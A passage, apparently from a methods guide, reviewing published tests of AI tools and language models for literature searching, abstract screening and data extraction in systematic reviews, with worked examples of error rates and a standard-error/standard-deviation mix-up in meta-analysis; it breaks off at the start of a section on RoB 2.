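These models are old, but newer ones may have some of the same weaknesses. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, a 2026 study that used GPT-5, found that GPT-written search strategies had fewer synonyms and subject headings than a librarian-supported search and were less well adapted to each database. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 studies of automated searching published by October 2025. Median recall was 17%, but recall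 ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool.

### AI search tools and documented searches

Elicit, SciSpace and Scite accept a question in ordinary language and return papers ranked by estimated relevance. A Boolean query returns every record that matches it, and another team can rerun it to check the result. With a ranked list, the user cannot see why a paper is missing. Tay points out in *Better AI Search Rubrics* that this may not matter to a student writing an essay, but a systematic reviewer has to know what was searched and whether the search can be repeated.

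In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder gave Elicit Pro the questions from four finished reviews (*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, 2025). For each question, Elicit selected 500 papers and screened them against criteria that the researchers had matched to the original review. After screening, Elicit had found an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches.

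The four reviews had 206 eligible publications in total, including 11 that only Elicit found. Elicit's lists of 500 contained 115 of the 206 (56%), and its screening then rejected 34 of those 115. Of the 91 missing from the lists, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searches. Most of the missed publications were therefore lost through the ranking and the limit of 500, and relatively few through gaps in the index.

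Elicit's precision of 41.8% can't be fairly compared with the original searches' 7.55%, because Elicit's figure is for papers left after screening and the other is for records before screening. Before screening, only about 6% of the papers in Elicit's lists of 500 were eligible. The 11 extra studies Elicit found are a better reason to use it alongside a database search, since at least six were missing from the main databases the reviewers had used.

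*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* (Sousa-Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues, 2026) tested Elicit, SciSpace and Scite in November 2024 on a review with 32 trials of mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies. Together the tools led the researchers to 18 of the trials (56.3%). All 18 were among the 21 trials published as full papers with a DOI, the standard identifier for online articles. The tools found none of the other 11, nine of which were unpublished trials with results in a registry. The tools also depended heavily on earlier reviewers' work. Elicit found 11 trials when asked for trials, and 18 once the researchers added the reference lists of the systematic reviews it returned.

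Leaving out 14 trials made little difference to the pooled results. For nasal symptoms in seasonal allergy, the average improvement over placebo was 0.98 points with the eight trials found by the AI tools and 0.95 points with all 17. But with only those eight trials, the reviewers would not have marked the evidence down for inconsistency, and its GRADE certainty rating would have been "high" instead of "moderate" if they had also ignored possible publication bias.

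When Sousa-Pinto and colleagues repeated their searches a month later, they found one additional trial. General chatbots have been much less consistent. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians entered the same prompts into six chat tools in August and September 2024, and different librarians mostly got different citations from the same tool. Of the 154 distinct citations from ChatGPT, 125 were to articles that did not exist. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, produced no such citations.

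ChatGPT has improved since then. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, tested ChatGPT-5 with web search between August 2025 and January 2026 on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. Experts who did not know which tool had found each article rated a median of 90% of ChatGPT's articles as relevant. The researchers then asked it for as many clinical studies as a published review of each topic had included, and its lists overlapped with the reviews by 42%. It still invented citations when asked for long lists on newer topics. ChatGPT-5 is therefore good at finding some relevant papers, but it does not find all of them, as a systematic review must.

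### Papers the tool cannot open

Many papers are behind paywalls, and some systems silently drop any paper they cannot open. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, tested three models on five reviews with 11,389 records. Before the test, the researchers removed 545 records whose full text they could not get, including 115 of the 485 records in one review. At least one of the removed papers was eligible, but the models' recall does not count it as missed.

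This also happens in reviews that people do themselves. Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, excluded nine papers at the full-text stage because they could not obtain them. Unread papers may still be eligible, so it is safer to list them separately. Someone can then try a library or write to the authors, and readers can see how many remain unread.

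### From written criteria to a decision

Looareesuwan and colleagues describe in detail how they turned eligibility criteria into a prompt. They used five example papers from each review, two eligible and three ineligible, and developed the prompt in stages:

1. The first version told the model to act as an assistant reviewer, and gave it the PICO criteria, the required study design and the abstract. The model had to give a verdict and a reason for any exclusion.
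2. The second had the model check one criterion at a time and stop at the first that the study failed.
3. In the third, the model had to find the relevant content for each criterion and compare the two before answering. If the abstract was unclear or silent, the model was to assume that the study met the criterion.
4. The reviewers then read the model's reasons for the five examples and reworded the criteria, aiming to lose no eligible study even if that meant more reading.
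5. For full texts they reversed the rule on doubtful cases, so that the model excluded a paper if any criterion was unclear.

The last rule is risky. A trial can be eligible but badly reported, and a human reviewer could write to its authors before deciding.

In *Prompting is all you need*, Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024) had already measured the effect of such changes, using a GPT-4 model from January 2024. On one set of abstracts, a basic prompt found 30% of the relevant studies. This rose to 74.5% when the model was told to reason before answering, and to 86.5% when it was told to reason through the criteria one by one. Adding the review's objectives and a reminder that abstracts leave things out raised it to 94.5%. Across ten reviews, the basic prompt found 53.4% of the relevant studies on average and the final prompt found 97.0%, while accuracy barely changed (89.8% and 88.4%).

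The same prompt worked better on some models than on others. Sensitivity on the first set of abstracts fell to 79.5% with the newer GPT-4o. A team that switches models should test its prompt again. For full texts, Cao and colleagues got better results by numbering the criteria and putting the instructions before and after the paper, since models can overlook material in the middle of a long text.

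Reviewers handle doubtful abstracts in several ways. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review on brittle bone disease, GPT-4o could answer "maybe", and the reviewers kept those studies for the next stage. GPT-4o kept 96 studies too many but found all 13 that the human reviewers finally selected. Wang, Qasem and colleagues had their models state a confidence from 0 to 100% and sent anything below 80% to a person. The models generate this number as text rather than calculating it as a probability, so a team should check whether low-confidence answers are wrong more often.

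When a model rates studies on a scale, the review team can choose the cut-off for inclusion. *SESR-Eval* (2025) tested different cut-offs on software engineering reviews. Recall fell from 1.00 at the most lenient cut-off to 0.23 at the strictest, while precision rose from 0.12 to 0.50.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 records

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant, and a tool screens them with 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity. That sensitivity is close to what otto-SR's developers report for its screening.

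| | Tool keeps | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,086 | 8,914 | 10,000 |

The tool misses four relevant studies and leaves 1,086 records to read, of which 8.8% are relevant. It reduces the reading by nearly nine tenths. Its accuracy is 90.1%, though a tool that excluded every record would be 99% accurate.

Nearly all the remaining work comes from the 10% of irrelevant records that the tool wrongly keeps. Raising specificity to 95% would cut the number of records left to check to 591. Raising sensitivity to 99% would add only three records, all of them studies the review needs.

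Researchers who test a screening tool on a balanced sample can easily overlook how many irrelevant records reviewers will still have to read. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested six models from the GPT-4 period on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, precision reached 0.927. On 119,695 records from the full searches, the best combinations of model and prompt had precision between 0.004 and 0.096. Sensitivity held up better, but it ranged from 0.756 to 1.000.

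### One model on its own

The simplest approach is to let one model decide. Shin, Hong and colleagues tested this in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (2026), using a review of antibiotics for preventing infection in artificial joints. They ran each model twice, three weeks apart. The table compares their results for screening titles and abstracts with those of Looareesuwan and colleagues and of Wang, Qasem and colleagues.

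| Test | Model | Records (relevant) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, October and November 2025 | GPT-5 | 165 (26) | 96%, then 85% |
| | GPT-5 Pro | same | 58% on average |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | same | 46% on average |
| Looareesuwan and colleagues, October 2024 to January 2026 | Llama 3.1 | 10,819 (181), five reviews | 90–100% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | same | 90–100% |
| | Qwen 2.5 | same | 77–89% |
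| Wang, Qasem and colleagues, published September 2026 | Llama 4 Scout | 150 (80) | 80% |
| | Llama 3.3 | same | 67.5% |

Newer or more expensive models were not reliably better. GPT-5 Pro had the highest accuracy in the joint-infection test, at 92.4%, but missed four in ten of the records the human reviewers had kept. GPT-5 found far more of them, but its average accuracy of 82.1% was lower than the 84.2% a tool would get by excluding every record.

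GPT-5 also changed its answers between runs. With the same prompt, it kept 62 records in the first run, including 25 of the 26 relevant ones, and 39 in the second, including 22 of the relevant ones. GPT-5 Pro was more consistent on abstracts, but on full texts its kappa with the human decisions went from 0.40 to 0.92.

The emergency-department figures are hard to interpret. Wang, Qasem and colleagues describe their 150 test records as a random sample of the 1,888 they screened, and they judged 80 of the 150 (about 53%) relevant. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 1,888 would have been relevant, but only 390 went on to full-text review. Either the sample was unusual or people applied the criteria more loosely in the test than in the review. One model missed 26 of the 80 relevant records and the other missed 16, too many for either to screen alone. The team used both models and had people settle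 disagreements and check low-confidence decisions.

Looareesuwan and colleagues' results look better, but they tested the two stages separately. When a model missed an eligible study at the abstract stage, they put it back before the full-text test. In a real review, that study would never reach the full-text stage, so a model that kept 95% of eligible studies at each stage would end up with about 90%.

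### Several models that must agree

*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) proposes accepting a decision only when three models from different companies agree, and leaving the rest to people. If three tools with the error rates in the worked example made unrelated errors, all three would reject about 1 in 16,000 relevant records. People would have to read the records on which the tools disagreed, about 2,700 of the 10,000.

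Real models share errors, so unanimous rejection is less safe than this calculation implies. Hilkenmeier and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using models from 2023 and 2024 such as GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models agreed on 57% to 85% of records. Among those, they found 85% to 100% of the relevant records, so in the worst case three models unanimously rejected about one in seven.

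The models agreed on 402 of 471 abstracts from the researchers' own review, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.92 on those 402. A majority vote on all 471 had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.78. Hilkenmeier and colleagues count this as an advantage for full agreement, but the majority vote also had to classify the 69 harder abstracts on which the models disagreed. A fairer test would compare the majority vote with full agreement plus human decisions on those 69.

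The stop criterion may be the more useful part of their proposal. Before the team relies on the models, at least two people screen 10% to 20% of the records and agree on the answers. If the models fall short of a preset standard on those records, the team goes back to screening by hand, having lost little time. This would protect the team if all three models do badly on the topic, as long as the sample contains enough relevant records to show it.

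A team that cares most about missed studies can keep any record that at least one model or person would keep. Sanghera and colleagues found 66 combinations of models, or of models and people, that kept every relevant record in their balanced set, but these also kept more irrelevant records.

### A model alongside human reviewers

A model can replace one of two human screeners. Single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies in the randomised trial described earlier. A single screener and a tool that misses 4% would together miss about 0.5% if their errors were unrelated, and probably more in practice. This saves at most half the screening time, because one person still reads everything.

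Using a model as a third reviewer adds a check but saves little or no reading. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 on three orthopaedic topics between September and November 2025, in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (2026). Two people and GPT-5 screened the same full texts, and a senior researcher settled every disagreement.

| Topic | Full texts (eligible) | GPT-5 sensitivity (95% CI) | GPT-5 specificity |
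|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder surgery in growing patients | 35 (9) | 100% (66.4–100) | 100% |
| Elbow fractures in children | 70 (15) | 93.3% (68.1–99.8) | 98.2% |
| Infection after ankle replacement | 146 (15) | 93.3% (68.1–99.8) | 100% |

The two human reviewers disagreed with each other on seven papers, and GPT-5 matched the senior researcher's decision on all seven. It also correctly rejected three papers that the reviewers had included. One was a fracture study with 19-year-old patients, although the criteria required patients under 18. Model fees were $0.84 to $3.29 per topic.

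GPT-5 wrongly excluded two papers. For one, it gave the reason that there was "No information in abstract, methods, results or tables" to confirm the population, treatments, outcomes or study design. Hardly any published paper lacks all four of these details, so the software may have failed to extract the text from the PDF. A person reading that reason would probably have opened the file, so it is worth having the model write down its reasons for excluding papers.

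These results probably overstate GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5 had already screened the abstracts, reducing 2,747 records to 35 for the shoulder topic, so any study it missed then was absent from the full-text test. The senior researcher also never looked at papers on which GPT-5 and both human reviewers agreed, so shared mistakes counted as correct answers. With only 39 eligible papers, the true sensitivity could be well below 93%. But the human reviewers would have kept both papers that GPT-5 wrongly rejected, so a team using it only as a third reviewer would not have lost them.

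### Ranking and when to stop

A general language model can also rank records by likely relevance, as active-learning tools do. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025 version) rank the 144,120 abstracts retrieved. They separated each trial's main report from supplementary papers such as protocols and subgroup analyses.

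The top 15% of the ranking contained 79.4% of the main reports and 65.1% of the supplementary papers. A reviewer working down the ranking would have had to read 89% of all abstracts before reaching the last main report, and 96% before reaching the last supplementary paper. Sung and colleagues could not explain why some included studies ranked so low.

They also tested the active-learning tool ASReview on ten of the reviews, screening at most 500 abstracts per review. It found 89% of the included publications after they had screened at most 5,000 of 80,298 abstracts, or about 6%. ASReview may therefore have ranked records better than GPT-5 did, though on fewer reviews. Because they stopped at 500, it is unknown how much further down the ranking the remaining 46 publications were.

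Stopping after a fixed number or share of records, such as 500 or 15%, does not account for how many relevant studies there are. A reviewer could instead stop after a long run of irrelevant records, but would still miss a relevant study ranked near the bottom. Reviewers can also read a random sample of the unread records before stopping. Suppose a team has read the top 1,500 of 10,000 records, then samples 300 of the other 8,500 and finds nothing relevant. It can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unread records are relevant, but that could still be 85 studies. To be equally confident that fewer than five relevant studies remain, it would have to read about 3,800 more records without finding one. Because relevant studies are so rare, this check can use up much of the time saved by stopping early.

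### Why results vary between reviews

Some criteria, such as whether patients took a named drug, are easy to check in an abstract, but others depend on details that abstracts often omit. The ankle review needed infection results after at least five years, and a paper may give the length of follow-up only in a table. A model that excludes unclear cases will do badly on such a review even if it reads every abstract correctly.

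Elicit's reasons for rejecting eligible studies in Lau and Golder's test show the same problem. It rejected some because they did not explicitly say they were set in Britain, and others because it was uncertain about the year of publication. It rejected one fertility trial for not explicitly reporting outcomes such as live births and miscarriages. The question had listed these as outcomes of interest, but Elicit treated them as requirements.

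Vague concepts cause a different problem because they make relevance hard to judge. The emergency-department review counted waiting times, length of stay and other signs of poor patient flow as relevant to overcrowding. Of the 390 papers that reached full-text review, the reviewers rejected 149 for irrelevant outcomes and 47 for not addressing efficiency or patient flow. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of the criteria.

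Researchers also define "relevant" differently. Shin and colleagues scored abstract screening against the 26 papers that people had kept for full-text review, only 15 of which made it into the final review. Looareesuwan and colleagues scored it against the final list of included studies. If a model rejects a borderline abstract that people kept, it loses points under the first method, but under the second it loses points only if the study was eventually included.

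Better wording can fix some of these problems, but a team comparing two prompts needs to run each more than once. GPT-5 found 25 relevant records in one run and 22 in the next with the same prompt, so finding three more after rewording a criterion could easily be chance.

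## Extracting data from papers

Data extraction produces dozens or hundreds of values per paper, whereas screening produces a single decision. A model can extract most of these values correctly and still make mistakes in the few that go into the meta-analysis.

### From a PDF to a checked value

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which table column it belongs to. Software therefore has to reconstruct the text and tables, and this step can cause more errors than the model does. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* tested models from 2023. GPT-4 got 68.8% of items right when it read the papers through a PDF plug-in, and 100% when the researchers gave it selected passages. GPT-4 also didn't have to search the whole paper when it was given passages, so reconstruction errors may not explain the entire gap.

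*Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) used an Adobe tool to split each paper into text, spreadsheets and images. The tool failed to extract usable text from eight of the 290 trials because those papers had too many pages. Scanned papers must first go through text-recognition software. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) left out scans too poor for such software, but in a real review someone would have to extract the data from those studies by hand.

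Next, the team defines each field, because a term like "sample size" can mean the number of people randomised, treated or analysed. Kataoka and colleagues had GPT-4o write descriptions of 67 fields, using the protocol and extraction manual from a review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. Their example instruction for sample size is to take the number of people recruited at the start, not the number in each arm or in the analysis.

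They then gave GPT-4o up to five papers with the human reviewers' answers and had it revise the descriptions. With five papers, accuracy on numbers rose from 67.5% to 73.4%, but with one, three or four it barely changed. Since 73.4% was the highest accuracy among 18 arrangements they tried, part of the gain may be luck. GPT-4o also sometimes overwrote a description with a value from an example paper, so someone should read the revised descriptions before using them.

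The team also has to decide how many fields to request at once and what to do about blanks. Kataoka and colleagues first asked for every field together, then tried groups of four and asked again about any field that GPT-4o had left blank. The second method raised accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3% on ten psoriasis trials, but lowered accuracy on numbers from 72.3% to 54.9% on the insomnia trials. Many of the insomnia fields should have stayed blank, and GPT-4o now left only 3% of those blank, down from 70%. Asking again helps when the information is in the paper, but it also makes the model more likely to fill in fields that have no answer.

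A well-designed prompt also asks for the source of each value. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, required models to name the section of the paper they had used and to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, keep every number attached to its study, comparison, population, outcome and time point. The model interprets the paper, and ordinary programs do the arithmetic and verify the source. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the paper, but confirming that the sentence concerns the right patients at the right week is much harder. Source passages also don't help reviewers find values that the model left out.

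The last step is to check the output. Having the same model review its own answers does little on average; in Li and colleagues' test, it raised the share of required items found by 1.8 percentage points. A second model is a more independent check. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 48 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, for $3.22 in model fees. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%). The paper's headline figure for fields where at least one model was fully correct is 95.1%, but the categories in its results add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%.

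Both models were partly correct on 28 fields and wrong on 15. A person who opened the paper only when the models disagreed would miss any of these 43 fields where both models gave the same answer.

A model can also replace one of two human extractors. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, published in January 2025, GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of items, and the researchers found errors in 5.2% of the data it extracted. A model can instead help check extracted data against the source documents, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a September 2026 review of a vaccine against a respiratory virus. The human author made the final decisions.

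### Descriptive fields and numerical results

Models extract a study's background details more accurately than its results. Starting in May 2024, Oami and colleagues tested three models on 36 studies used for a Japanese sepsis guideline. For background fields such as study design and eligibility criteria, the share of answers without errors ranged from 81.6% for ChatGPT-4o to 92.4% for Claude 3 Sonnet. For outcomes such as deaths, it ranged from 27.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 80.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Repeated runs also matched less often on outcomes (45% to 66% of items) than on background fields (76% to 91%).

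Part of the gap in accuracy between text and numbers comes from stricter marking of numbers. Oami and colleagues accepted a description if about 80% of its content was right, but a number had to be entirely right. Kataoka and colleagues also required numbers to match exactly, while two people judged whether text had the same meaning. On five recent insomnia trials, o3 scored 81.7% on text and 74.2% on numbers, and a looser rule for numbers might have narrowed that difference.

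Numbers are also harder to choose, for both models and people, because a trial report often contains several versions of the same figure. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the field was for the percentage of participants in the intervention group who were male, which was 5%, but the model entered the percentage for all participants, which was 10%.

Better prompts and models can close much of the gap. In April 2025, Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 trials from six meta-analyses of high blood pressure, diabetes and bone or joint problems. With a generic prompt, the best model found 75% of the basic study information but only 45% of the statistical results. When the prompt named the outcomes the meta-analysis needed, the best figures rose to 84% and 76%. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest of the three, still found only 38% of the statistical results.

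### Missing, wrong and invented values

Oami and colleagues call a value missing if it is in the paper but the model did not extract it. They call it incorrect if the model took it from the wrong population, outcome, time point, treatment group or analysis, and fabricated if the model made it up. A reviewer can correct an incorrect value by looking at the source passage, but to find a missing one they may have to search the whole paper, including its supplements, because a blank looks the same as a value the trial never reported.

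In Li and colleagues' test, missing fields made up 87.8% of all errors and wrong values 10.3%. The rest were wrong units or vague answers, such as "randomized" instead of a description of how the researchers had randomised people. Fields were missing partly because the generic prompt did not list the outcomes the review needed, such as grip strength at three months. When the prompt named the outcomes, the share of required items found rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

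Kataoka and colleagues found the reverse pattern. On the five recent trials, o3 filled in 93.5% of the required fields but entered the correct value in only 74.9%. It therefore gave a wrong value for about 19% and left about 6.5% blank. Their prompts described every field, which probably explains why o3 left so few blank. Describing a field seems to turn some omissions into correct answers and others into wrong ones. A team that improves its prompts should therefore expect more of the remaining errors to be wrong values, which are harder to spot than blanks.

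For some of those wrong values, no model could have found the correct answer in the paper. The human reviewers had filled in some fields in Kataoka and colleagues' datasets by writing to the trial's authors.

Invented values are the rarest kind of error. In Oami and colleagues' first session, each combination of model and prompt produced zero to five fabricated values among 208 outcome items. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on background fields, with 11 fabrications among 504 items under the original prompt. Li and colleagues labelled every wrong value "hallucinated", including real numbers from the wrong group, so their figures don't show how often models invent data.

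However, a single fabrication can do a lot of damage. Cochrane's training slides from March 2025 describe a test in which Claude 2 made up the data for an entire treatment group. Readers could not have detected this from its overall accuracy, which was 96.3% (154 of 160 items). The test used the same ten psoriasis trials on which Kataoka and colleagues later tried GPT-4o.

### Claude with a human check, in six working reviews

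Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested extraction with Claude inside six real reviews that were then under way, a design called a study within reviews. For each study in those reviews, one group used Claude to extract the data and had a person verify the output, while another group extracted the same data without AI. The Claude versions were 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now old.

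The six reviews supplied 9,341 data items from 63 studies. Adjudicators compared both methods' answers with a reference standard, without knowing which method had produced each answer. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls that standard "enhanced human data extraction".

| Measure (95% confidence interval) | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
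| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4–91.6) | 89.0% (88.3–89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6–90.1) | 86.5% (85.7–87.3) |
| Precision | 99.2% (99.0–99.4) | 98.9% (98.6–99.1) |
| Items with any error | 9.0% (8.4–9.6) | 11.0% (10.4–11.7) |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |

Claude with a human check was slightly more accurate than the other method, mostly because it missed fewer items. The rates of major errors were too close to tell which method had fewer. With about 148 items per study, each method left roughly four major errors per study on average.

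The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. The confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but the items come from only 63 studies, and one badly written paper can cause dozens of errors. The preprint concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The journal version concludes only that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative", which fits the evidence better.

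The two methods gave the same answer for 77.2% of items. If one was wrong on 9% and the other on 11%, both must have been right on at least 80%, so some of the differing answers must both have been acceptable, perhaps because one gave more detail. Gartlehner and colleagues say that comparing answers and classifying errors required subjective judgement. How often a tool disagrees with a human extractor is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate.

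Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. At that rate, a review with 20 studies would save about 14 hours. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, a test on cancer reviews, extraction took 4.5 minutes with the model alone, 64.5 minutes with a human check and about 240 minutes by hand. Checking took 60 of the 64.5 minutes, so a faster model would save at most 4.5 minutes more. Precision was 98.2% and sensitivity was 96.6%.

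A person reviewed every answer in the AI group, so the study can't show how accurate Claude was by itself. It supports using a model to prepare a first draft for a human reviewer, but not removing the reviewer.

### Why the published figures differ so much

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025), a systematic review of such tests, found that a median of 14% of extractions were incorrect, with a maximum of 31%. Results from later tests vary just as widely. Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues, who all work for the consultancy Bridge Medical Consulting, report the highest scores. Their paper, *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, describes a two-year programme that compared AI output with human-extracted data from finished reviews, covering 51,352 data points from clinical trials and other medical studies. Median completeness was 92% (range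 85% to 98%), and median accuracy was 100% (range 98% to 100%).

Some of the lowest scores come from *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), which tested 22 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The best model identified the publication year 97% of the time. For open-ended fields, the best models recovered only 30% of the evaluation findings and 25% of the limitations that the researchers had recorded.

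| Test | Model | Human involvement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, published 2025 | A person verified the output | 91.0% accuracy |
| Kharawala and colleagues | Several AI systems over two years | Experts oversaw the work | 98–100% accuracy, 85–98% completeness |
| Kataoka and colleagues | o3, released April 2025 | None during extraction | 75.3% accuracy |
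| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, April 2025 | None during extraction | Statistical results: 95% precision, 76% sensitivity |
| Zabaleta and Lin | Best of 22 open-weight models, published September 2026 | None during extraction | 97% for year, at most 30% of open-ended findings |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from how the studies define accuracy. Kharawala and colleagues define it as the proportion of AI-extracted data that matched the data humans extracted, and report omissions separately as completeness. Gartlehner and colleagues count omissions as errors. Their precision of 99.2% is therefore a better match for the programme's accuracy of 98% to 100%, and their sensitivity of 89.4% falls within its range for completeness. The two sets of results are much closer than they look from the accuracy figures of 91% and 100%. In both, the values the system returned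 were usually right, and the main problem was omissions. Kharawala and colleagues found more omissions in papers with several subgroups, a lot of data or results that were not statistically significant. Omitting non-significant results is a particular concern because it would make treatments look better than they are.

Kataoka and colleagues use the strictest rule, marking a model down for a wrong value, a missing value or any entry in a field that the human reviewers left blank. Zabaleta and Lin score fields that can have several labels by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of labels chosen by both the model and the researchers divided by the number of different labels chosen by either. If the researchers chose "screening" and "extraction" and the model chose "screening" and "search", the score is one third, although the model found half of the right labels. Their top score of 0.37 for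 a paper's computational approach therefore does not mean that 37% of answers were right.

Precision can be misleading on its own. In *SciLitBench*, a Llama 3 model had the highest precision for evaluation findings, at 92%, but recovered about 1% of them.

The choice of fields matters just as much. On the psoriasis trials, GPT-4o identified all ten first authors but gave the correct number of patients analysed for only two trials when it handled every field at once. Adding more fields like the first author would have raised its average without making it more useful for a meta-analysis. The low scores in *SciLitBench* come from more subjective fields, such as a paper's limitations, which two researchers might well list differently. Those scores are weak evidence of how well a model extracts the number of deaths from a trial report.

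Scores also depend on the model. With the same prompts and the same five trials, GPT-4o scored 61.6% and o3 scored 75.3%. In the knee-ligament test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were each fully correct on about 85% of fields, where a fully correct answer had to include every average, range and percentage the paper gave. That test covered only eight studies. The surgeon in training who graded the answers had also helped write the reference standard and knew which answers came from the models.

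The effect of human checking is harder to isolate. The older Claude models in Gartlehner and colleagues' study scored higher than o3 did later, but a person had corrected the Claude models' output, and the two tests also used different fields and marking. otto-SR's developers report 93.1% accuracy for extraction, but that figure also depends on the fields, marking and reference standard they used.

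Even a model with high average accuracy can make at least one error in most papers. Zabaleta and Lin ran Llama 3.3 through screening and then extraction, and it extracted every field they evaluated correctly for only 4 of the 33 papers that reached extraction. If a model is right on 98% of items and its errors are unrelated, it has about a 5% chance of extracting all the items correctly from a paper with 148 of them. Whether the errors matter depends on which items are wrong.

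### One wrong standard deviation

A person or a model can easily enter a standard error where the review needs a standard deviation, because papers report either one, sometimes with only "±" in front of it. The standard deviation describes how much patients differ from one another. The standard error describes how precisely the trial has measured the average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. If a trial has 100 patients in each arm and their pain scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both arms, the standard error in each arm is 10 / √100 = 1, and confusing the two would put 1 in the review instead of 10.

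The variance of the difference between the two arms is

SD²/n₁ + SD²/n₂ = 100/100 + 100/100 = 2

With 1 entered as the standard deviation, the variance of the trial's estimate becomes 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. A fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, weights each trial by one divided by its variance, so this trial's weight rises from 0.5 to 50.

Suppose the meta-analysis contains ten trials of this size. Nine found that the treatment reduced pain by 1 point, and the one with the error found a reduction of 5 points.

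| Data entered | Analysis | Weight of the trial | Pooled reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fixed-effect | 10% | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) |
| Standard error as standard deviation | Fixed-effect | 92% | 4.67 (4.40 to 4.94) |
| Standard error as standard deviation | Random-effects | 13% | 1.50 (−0.29 to 3.30) |

The error more than triples the estimated benefit and makes it look far more precise. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to vary between trials, limits the trial's weight. With the common DerSimonian–Laird method, the estimate is nearly right, but the error makes the trials appear to disagree, which widens the confidence interval until it includes the value for no benefit and can hide a real effect.

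If the trials used different scales, reviewers would divide each difference by its standard deviation before pooling, so mistaking the standard error for the standard deviation would also inflate the trial's own result tenfold. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a published meta-analysis in which reviewers made this mistake. Athletes in one study had improved their squat from 123 to 148 kg. The reviewers divided by the standard error of 1.7 kg instead of the standard deviation of 7.7 kg, and got an effect size of 14.1 instead of 3.1.

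People often confuse standard errors with standard deviations. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists this among the most common data entry errors. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, cites a review that found statistical errors in 45% of meta-analyses, of which this one was the most common. A model trained on published papers may make the same mistake, because those papers contain the same ambiguous tables.

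In a test with 9,341 items, one such error would lower accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary software can catch the error by recalculating the trial's confidence interval from the extracted numbers and comparing it with the one in the paper. Here the paper would report a reduction of 5 points, plus or minus about 2.8, and the extracted data would give 5, plus or minus 0.28.

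## Judging the quality of trials and of finished reviews

Reviewers can copy every number from a trial correctly and still be misled if the researchers ran the trial badly. A finished review can also mislead readers if its authors missed trials or ignored flaws in the ones they found. Standard questionnaires exist for judging both trials and reviews. Some questions ask for a fact stated in the paper, which a language model can usually find. Others ask what probably happened when the paper doesn't say.

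### How RoB 2 turns answers into a rating

Reviewers apply RoB 2 to one result at a time, because a trial can measure deaths reliably but pain poorly. They answer up to 22 "signalling questions" in five domains.

| Domain | Questions | Example |
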